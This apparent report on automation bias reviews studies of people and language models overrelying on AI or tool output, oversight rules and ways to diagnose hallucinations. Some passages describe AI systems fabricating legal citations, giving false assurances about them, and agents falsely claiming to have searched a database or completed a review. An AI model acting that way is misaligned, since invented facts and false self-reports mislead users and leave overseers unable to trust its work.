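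If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases would be about twice as large as the average over all six. But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. It does not show that the physicians would have done better without an assistant. The result suggests that a short course is not enough to protect doctors, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped somewhat.

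The other experiment did not use generative AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

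According to the review, generative AI plausibly makes automation bias more likely because fluent, assured wording may convey more confidence than the output warrants, but it found no study that tested this directly. The radiologists saw only a category number, yet they deferred to the AI more often than participants in many chatbot experiments did, so a strong effect evidently doesn't require fluent explanations. Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversations with bare hints suggests, however, that such explanations can add to the effect.

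### Studies that found little or no effect

Participants who know the work and care about the result may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had experts do tasks like those in their own jobs. Five of the nine that did recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When studies did find automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

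Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the suggestion may be sensible when the task has no real consequences. By Moray's standard, some of what these studies measured may not be bias. Yet expertise and a realistic task are not enough by themselves to prevent automation bias, since Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had both. Those radiologists had more reason to trust the next suggestion than participants in many experiments do, because they had just seen ten correct ones in a row.

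A trial in ordinary medical practice found no sign that doctors copied an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did no better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either.

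The trial's report presents this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems fair for wholesale copying, but automation bias concerns what doctors do when the advice is wrong. If the chatbot was usually right, doctors who trusted it completely might have written much the same notes as doctors who checked every word. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at the cases in which the chatbot made a mistake.

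### AI systems that defer to tools

Software increasingly passes the output of one system to another, with no person in between. For example, a language model that checks code for security flaws may receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models that receive such notes show something like automation bias. The study used pairs of real functions, each pair consisting of a function with a known flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it.

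Liu and Gao gave the models true and false notes about the same operations in the same functions. The false notes were either false assurances, which reported a safety check that was missing, or false alarms, which reported a check as missing when it was there. The models also had the code, so they could have refuted either kind of false note by reading the code.

To measure deference, Liu and Gao calculated how far a false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes. The shift for false assurances is

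P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes),

and the shift for false alarms is the same with "vulnerable" in place of "safe". For DeepSeek's model without reasoning, false assurances reduced the share of flawed functions it detected from 75% to 64%, a shift of about +0.11. False alarms increased the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, a shift of about −0.12. So the model accepted some of the false assurances, but false alarms made it more accurate.

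False assurances mislead models more than false alarms do, probably because an alarm points to a particular place in the code, where the model looks for the supposedly missing check and finds it. An assurance prompts no such search. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances again shifted verdicts more than false alarms did, by 0.16 on average. Four of the seven detected 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws after false assurances. Two models in the original test were not misled, but both called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes contained.

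Other models make the opposite mistake and check too much. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, applied a standard of the kind Moray wanted. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions while working with an unreliable partner. Each scenario fully stated the costs and the rules for the partner's performance, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

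In 32 scenarios, testing the partner's work cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 still paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol bought it. Often the result could not have changed the next decision. These models checked too often when the choice to check was explicit, whereas the models Liu and Gao studied failed to check claims presented as background information.

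Stated trust predicts behaviour poorly in language models, as it does in people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that eight models from 2024, when asked to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms, all rated the humans higher on average. The models then saw ten predictions from each, with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and had to bet on the better predictor. They bet on the algorithm more often, and several were much worse at identifying the better predictor when it was human.

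"Automation bias" describes the behaviour reasonably well when a model clears flawed code because of a false note, but the term is misleading if it suggests that the cause is the same as in people. Mosier and Skitka were describing a way to save mental effort, and Liu and Gao's results don't show that a model accepts an assurance for that reason. "Complacency" fits even less well. A model that starts each audit with an empty context can't grow careless after twenty minutes of reliable service, although an agent whose context contains a long run of correct tool results might do something similar.

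## Which safeguards reduce automation bias?

Automation bias falls when people have to think about a question before they accept an AI's answer, and when the answer is easy to check. No known measure eliminates the bias, and many of the experiments used decision aids simpler than today's chatbots. Warnings, short courses and human sign-off reduce it less than many policymakers assume.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

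A **cognitive forcing function** is a feature that makes people think through a decision before they can make it. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic pauses this way. People who form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, but if they see the answer first, they may only look for reasons to accept it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, not a generative model, suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people chose first and could change their minds after seeing the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if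 they clicked a button. The table compares these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI, explanation shown at once | AI, forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

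Forced pauses more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so people must have made fewer correct choices when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% with immediate explanations and about 67% with a forced pause.

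If those rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, people would choose correctly on about 69% of all questions with immediate explanations and 65% with forced pauses. This projection is rough because the estimates have margins of error of several points and people might treat a better AI differently. Still, forced pauses make the most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

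The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than waiting. Deciding first does leave a record of the person's own judgement, which lets an employer see how often the AI changed it for better or worse. But it also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save. It suits a radiologist, who can rate a scan before seeing the AI's rating, better than a lawyer, who would have to write a memo before reading the assistant's draft and would then have little need for the draft.

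Users also found the forced pauses significantly more complex. They were slightly less keen to use these designs often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), though that difference could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one that encourages automation bias.

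On the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forced pauses clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the suggestion was wrong, their share of right answers rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. On the easier part, choosing the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

In a more recent experiment with generative AI, 214 people reviewed the AI's plan for a piece of writing (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Of the forcing functions compared, Assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, but users rated another, WhatIf, as more helpful. Reviewing the plan also seems a sensible way to limit the extra work of checking, since a plan is much shorter than a finished draft.

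### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations often make people trust an AI more whether or not it is right, even though they should help people notice bad reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

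*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as estimating the total oneself. Someone who wants to save effort will skip both tasks and accept the AI's answer.

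One experiment used mazes and a simulated AI that picked the correct exit out of four 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Without the highlighting, people accepted wrong exits more often as the mazes got harder. Highlighting made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, where following a highlighted route is much quicker than solving the maze.

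Other experiments in the series varied how much effort checking took. A route written out as "left, up, right" is harder to check than a highlighted one, and explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers. Similarly, people in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz were somewhat more careful when money was at stake.

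The mazes were a best case for explanations, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. Three fluent paragraphs on why *Harrow* supports the client would give the lawyer more to check, whereas a link to the decision in a court database would let her find out in seconds that the decision isn't there.

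In the earlier citation example, a five-minute check was worthwhile if more than about one citation in 1,140 was invented. If a link to the exact passage cuts the check to 30 seconds and catches errors equally well, the threshold falls to about one in 11,400. This is a strong argument for such links, but it doesn't show that people will open them. Sunnie Kim and colleagues' experiment supports giving sources in general, but it did not compare links to exact passages with links to whole pages.

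Some users may also treat a link as proof, although Fan and colleagues found that models with web search often cite real papers that do not support the claim. Links show only what the model used, so they would not have led the lawyer to the warning on page nine that the summary left out.

Showing people the evidence itself is a better safeguard than showing them a model's summary of it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as those who read search results, and faster. But they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong, and showing people both was no better than showing search results alone.

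### How an AI words its doubts

A warning can direct a person's limited attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. But in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, adding a message with the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than the explanation alone.

Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than using numbers in some settings. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubts such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This may be because first-person doubts are about the system's own reliability, while impersonal ones could mean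 that medical experts disagree.

First-person wording may encourage people to think of the software as a person. A bigger problem is that hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so rewording the existing hedges could not have warned anyone about them. If developers add a hedge to every answer, users cannot tell from the hedges which answers to check.

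Mark Steyvers and colleagues report in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations increased people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. Matching the wording this way depends on the uncertainty measures in the previous sections, so it does not help with persistent errors to which the model assigns high confidence.

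### Planted errors, training and accountability

A person who reviews the output of a very good model is looking for errors that rarely appear, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport screeners face the same difficulty. Airports insert images of guns and knives into X-ray pictures of real luggage, partly to keep screeners looking for things they almost never see, and tell each screener afterwards whether she caught them.

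Planted errors come with feedback, without which the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not tell a helpful adviser from an unhelpful one.

The method also measures a reviewer's **catch rate**, the share of a system's errors that she detects. Suppose an insurer plants 40 errors in a month of AI-written letters. The reviewer finds 30 of them, along with 15 genuine errors. Her estimated catch rate is 75%, so the letters probably contained about 20 genuine errors (15 / 0.75), and she missed about five. With only 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%.

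This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most misspelled figures but missed most of those that broke a reporting rule, so an insurer that planted only misspellings would greatly overrate its reviewers. The insurer also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before a letter goes out. Most of the evidence for planting errors comes from visual search and older automation, and it is still unclear how well the method works for reviewers of AI-written text.

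Letting people experience automation failures during training has a similar purpose. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Training that only describes the problem seems less effective. The physicians in Pakistan had twenty hours of AI training, but flawed advice still lowered their diagnostic scores. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors in a flight simulation but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people can remember to question an instruction when it appears, but a missing warning gives them no such cue. Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical research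 in which pausing before a decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

*Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports that students in the laboratory made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make professional pilots feel accountable. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel responsible, so this does not show that employers can get the same result by threatening punishment.

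Accountability did not stop Schwartz or the many lawyers who have since filed invented citations. Penalties make the consequences of an error worse, but they do not make checking quicker. A lawyer who thinks an invented case is nearly impossible will see little reason to worry about the penalty.

Instructions are also unreliable with language models. Liu and Gao tried several ways of telling models to treat a code analyser's notes with caution, and the most promising one failed when they repeated it on new code. In an early trial, a model judged 11 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without a checklist, but only five or six when the same facts were presented as one, because it called more functions safe after working through the items.

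Liu and Gao got better results by having the model compare each note with the code in a separate call, then showing it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances, and didn't lower it when the notes were true. Another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The method requires extra computation for each claim.

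### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Organizations often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to approve the output. That person can prevent harm only with enough time, information that does not come from the AI, the competence to judge the output and the authority to reject it.

Suppose a hospital employee must approve 200 AI-written summaries in an eight-hour day, and comparing one with the patient's record takes 15 minutes. She can compare only 32, or 16%, and can approve the other 168 only on whether they look plausible. If she has no access to the records, she cannot notice that a summary omits an allergy, however long she spends on it. And if her manager questions every rejection but never an approval, she has an incentive to approve.

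A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because reviewers who trust the same fluent text are likely to miss the same errors. If two people each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would miss only 16%. In Skitka, Mosier and colleagues' study of training, students working in pairs made omission and commission errors as often as students working alone.

Ben Green argues against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight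 works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopts it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person and increase it when the person was better. As models improve, a reviewer may therefore remove more right answers than wrong ones. But oversight is not only for accuracy, since a person refused a benefit may also need someone who can hear their objection.

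Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when it is badly designed. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Most reviewers in online experiments lack at least some of these, so their failures are weaker evidence of how a professional who has all four would perform.

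In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to an American child welfare hotline with the help of a computed risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. They did not depend on the score alone, because they also had the caller's allegations and the family's history with the agency.

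This case shows that people can notice some mistakes in ordinary work when they have independent information. It involves one agency and an older statistical tool, so it does not show that reviewers can catch a language model's more plausible errors. The finding is compatible with Green's main proposal, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. A trial with planted errors could provide that proof directly.

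### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under Article 14, providers (companies that develop high-risk AI systems or market them under their own names) must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

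These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, following a European Commission proposal from November 2025. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and kept the Act's core requirements, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

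Even then, Article 14 will not apply to many systems. The Act treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not a general assistant that a private lawyer uses for the same purpose. The amendment also confirms that a provider can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if the same model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date and its design has not changed significantly. The Commission can limit Article 14 for AI in some regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

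| Provision | Who has to act | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design that allows effective oversight, including awareness of automation bias | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |
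| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support their staff's AI literacy | In force |
| NIST's generative AI guidance | Any organization that chooses to follow it | Policies, testing and monitoring for the way people work with AI | Voluntary |

The amendment also softened Article 4, which had required organizations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training achieved little in the physician trial, so this change probably matters less for automation bias than the delay to Article 14.

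The Article 14 clause on automation bias is rather weak, because awareness alone does not reliably change behaviour. The general requirement for effective oversight could support stricter demands, such as a minimum catch rate or access to the original documents. Technical standards may settle how providers can meet that requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development.

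Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important, given that pairs of students who worked together did no better than individuals.

NIST lists confabulation and "Human-AI Configuration" as separate risks of generative AI. The second includes both automation bias and unwarranted aversion to AI. NIST warns that automation bias can make the risks of confabulation worse. A false statement does more harm when nobody checks it, so an organization that only reduces its model's error rate has dealt with only part of the problem.

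NIST's suggested actions are broad. It advises organizations to define acceptable uses, including the kinds of question an application should refuse, to involve future users in testing the system, and to test human proficiency separately from the AI. Separate tests are useful because an organization can't infer from a model's 95% accuracy how many of the remaining errors users will catch. NIST also recommends continuously monitoring the results that people and AI achieve together, but it sets no target for them.

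## How can one tell which safeguard a particular failure needs?

A few simple tests will usually show which safeguard a failure needs. Repeating the question, for example, can distinguish wrong answers that look alike, because some errors disappear while others come back every time. Researchers often skip such tests. Of the 91 hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether rewording the question or changing the settings removed the error.

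The tests require a record of the prompt, any documents in it, the model's version and settings, the model's actions, and what the reviewer saw and did. An organization that keeps only the finished document will often have to guess at the cause.

### Six questions to ask

If the model was given a document to work from, a person or a program first compares each claim in the output with that document. This finds faithfulness errors, and doing it before anyone uses the output is the safeguard against them. If a claim matches the document but is false, the document is wrong. The comparison can't reveal this, so someone has to find evidence that doesn't derive from the document.

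The next check is whether the answer changes when someone asks again. Repeating the question word for word at the model's normal settings shows whether the error is arbitrary, and rewording it shows whether the error depends on the phrasing. For the rewording test, Kim and colleagues recommend about ten versions that add no hints, with little or no randomness in the sampling. Each attempt should start a new conversation, because models often repeat their own earlier errors within one.

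If a model sometimes gives the right answer, comparing several of its answers or changing the prompt may be enough. A model that never gives the right answer needs information from an outside source, whether or not its wrong answers vary.

Repeating a request helps to identify invented citations, at least with small and mid-sized models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten such models for academic references, repeated each request three times and looked the references up in three databases. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between different models was a similarly good sign that a reference was real. One in nine of the repeated references still had no match, although the databases miss some real works: a web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references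 existed. Repetition is therefore a good way to decide which references to look up first, but it does not replace looking them up.

Some models will express uncertainty if the prompt allows it. A tester can check for this by repeating the question with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The tester should also include questions the model can answer, to see how many correct answers are lost when the instruction is added. If the model now abstains where it used to be wrong, the instruction is an easy safeguard, and the software can send those questions to a search tool.

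Other models give little warning when they are wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. A Gemma model of comparable size did so about 43 percentage points less often, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. On ordinary factual questions, the audited model's confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether it was right, so its users need an outside check or a different model. Rewording the question is also worth trying, because *HACK* (2025) identifies cases in which models were certain of a wrong answer despite having the right one stored.

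It helps to identify claims about the model's own actions or reasoning before running any other test, because they need different evidence. An assistant may claim on all ten runs that it searched a database, even if it never did, and the repetition test would count that as a consistent answer. Claimed actions should be checked against a log, and claimed reasons should be tested by changing the supposed reason and rerunning the model.

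None of these tests can find omissions, because they all start from claims in the output. To find an omission, someone has to start from the source, list what the task requires and look for each item in the output. For the freight company's letter in the first section, the list would include every deadline, so it would include the warning on page nine. The person who makes the list should not read the summary first, because it might shape what they look for. A similar list can then be the safeguard for later letters.

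The remaining question is whether the reviewer could have caught the error, and whether she would have done so without the AI. If she lacked the original documents, the time or the expertise, she could not have caught it, and the organization should fix that before considering automation bias. If she could have caught it, a comparison can show whether the AI made a difference. Suppose 90% of lawyers notice the Friday deadline when they have only the letter, but only 50% do when they also have the AI's summary. The AI is then causing many of the misses, and it makes sense to have lawyers note the deadlines before they open the summary. If half of the lawyers miss the deadline either way, that safeguard will probably help less than training would.

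Invented material needs a slightly different comparison, because without the AI there would be no *Harrow* to catch. A law firm could give all its reviewers the same memo, telling half that a trainee wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If only the first group looks up the cases, the second is trusting the AI too much. If neither group does, the firm has a general problem with checking. A single incident can't show which problem occurred, because nobody can rerun it with the same person and no AI.

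| Question | Test | Matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output conflict with a supplied source? | Compare each claim with the source | Source check before use |
| Does it match the source but remain false? | Look for evidence that does not derive from that source | Better sources, checks for retractions |
| Does the answer change on repetition or rewording? | Repeat the question, then reword it about ten times | Comparing several answers, or a better prompt |
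| Is it wrong every time? | Same as above | Outside information |
| Does the model admit uncertainty when allowed? | Permit "I don't know" and include answerable questions | Instruction to abstain, then a search |
| Is the claim about the model's own reasoning or actions? | Read the log, or change the supposed reason and rerun | Logs the model cannot alter |
| Is something missing? | List what the task requires, working from the source | Checklist made before reading the output |
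| Was the reviewer unable to catch it? | Check her access, time and expertise | Original documents, more time, another reviewer |
| Was she able to, but less likely to with the AI? | Compare reviewers with and without the AI | Deciding first, easier checks, planted errors |

The categories overlap. If an agent claims a complete review but never opened half the files, its false self-report also hides an omission. Answers can vary from run to run and all be wrong, in which case comparing them flags the error but can't correct it. A model may also give the same wrong answer under every wording until it is allowed to say "I don't know". In such cases an organization may need more than one safeguard, or may find that the cheapest one is enough.

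### Invented cases in court

A single case can involve several kinds of failure. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case with the invented *Varghese* decision, Charlotin's database lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Nobody had given ChatGPT any legal documents, so there was no source to compare its output with. Looking up each citation would have exposed the fabricated decisions but not the misrepresented ones. Castel gives an example of misrepresentation in which the fake *Varghese* opinion cites a genuine ruling as authority on a bankruptcy question. That ruling is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the question.

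Schwartz's wording may also have mattered. ChatGPT's first answer cited no case law. Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". Naser similarly found that none of 3,030 answers contained an academic reference unless the prompt had asked for references. Anyone investigating an incident should therefore repeat the exact request, not just the general question.

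The order of events can also change the diagnosis. Schwartz first implied that ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese* had misled him. He later said he had asked for them only after a court order in May 2023, when he already suspected the case was fake. If the later account is true, ChatGPT's false assurances can't have caused the filing in March, and a log of its searches would not have prevented that filing. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith, so it is hard to know which to believe.

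Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, so he could have caught the fakes. Without ChatGPT he would have been short of cases, because his firm's research subscription had limited access to federal decisions, but he would not have cited invented ones. Peter LoDuca trusted Schwartz and would presumably have signed the brief unchecked even if AI had played no part. Making Schwartz pause before accepting ChatGPT's answers would have addressed only his own mistake, while requiring whoever signs a brief to open every decision it cites would have addressed LoDuca's as well.

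Charlotin's count, which Robert put at 2,334 cases in late November 2026, includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It can be hard to establish where a false citation came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the citations got there, but denied that generative AI had written the passage. The court removed the citations and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where they came from. Nobody can therefore say which safeguard would have kept them out of the draft, but looking them up before filing would have caught them whatever their origin.

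Lawyers may also use AI unintentionally. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a made-up case in the High Court in London. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. An office that logged only its staff's use of chatbots would have no record of this AI use.

The wrong remedy can leave an error in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. To fix that account, he would have had to read the decisions and compare his argument with them. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he knew about the risks of AI.

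Even a real case that says what the brief claims is no use if a later court has overturned it. To catch this error, Hicks recommends a citator, a tool that tracks whether later decisions have weakened or overturned a case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Read literally, the rule doesn't require them to check whether those authorities are still good law.

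### Invented references at conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for references to nonexistent works in 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They found that 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 contained at least one such reference, and all 295 had passed review.

Software compared the titles of references with databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked by hand. Only about 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 59 of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references. A single flag usually means a scanning or formatting error, so title matching is useful for choosing which papers to check but is a poor basis for accusing someone of inventing a reference.

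Reviewers could hardly have checked every reference themselves. A typical paper had 39 references, and reviewers in the round that led to EMNLP 2025 handled an average of 3.2 papers each, or about 125 references. At five minutes per reference, checking them all would take more than ten hours, nearly all of it spent confirming real works. Automation bias is a poor explanation for what the reviewers missed, because they were judging other researchers' papers, not accepting advice from an AI. Sakai and colleagues recommend automatic checks for authors before submission and for conference organizers afterwards, which fits the view that reviewers lacked the time to check.

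An invented reference doesn't prove that these papers' authors trusted a chatbot too much, though they may have. Google Scholar listed at least one ACL paper that does not exist, and more than one real paper cited it. An author who copied that entry may never have used AI. The safeguard in either case is to open the cited work, which catches the error.

The problem extends beyond these conferences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four large collections of research papers and estimated that these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They compared the share of unmatched references before and after chatbots came into use, so they did not have to decide where any single reference came from. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that do not seem to exist. A lookup that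 accepts any listed title will become less reliable as these entries accumulate.

Zhao and colleagues also found that about 79% of the nonexistent references in submissions to arXiv, a preprint server, passed moderation, and that 85% of those in a set of biology preprints remained in the published version. arXiv's moderators do not try to check every reference list, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of how carefully they do their job.

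### Bixonimania

A claim can pass a source check and still be entirely false. In 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkens the skin around them. They described it in a blog post and two papers on a preprint server. The hoax included obvious clues, such as thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Chatbots still presented the disease as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light.

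Bixonimania was described in preprints, unlike the invented terms in Jung and Gonen's tests, which appeared in none of the documents they searched. Suppose a chatbot finds one of the preprints and summarizes it accurately. The summary has no faithfulness error, because it agrees with its source, but it does have a factuality error. Repeating the question may not help, because the same preprint can support the same answer every time. Asking several models may not help either if they all learned from the preprint or found it by searching. The useful test is to trace the claim to its origin and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the same papers, such as reports of patients from doctors unconnected to the people who named the disease.

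Counting sources is not enough. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited one of the preprints, then retracted the paper in March 2026. Until then, a careful reader could have found peer-reviewed support for the disease.

Whether a reviewer could have caught the hoax depends on what she saw and knew. Anyone who read the preprint closely could have noticed the reference to Starfleet Academy, and a doctor might have wondered why an eye complaint had a name ending in "-mania", a psychiatric term. A patient who read only the chatbot's answer had little to go on. A link to the source would have helped, as would a search tool that favours established medical references and excludes retracted papers. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment, but those corrections do not protect users from other false papers.

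### When the model improves and the reviewer relaxes

An organization can't judge a safeguard for the model separately from the people who review its output, because the harm depends on both. The number of errors that get through is

documents × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

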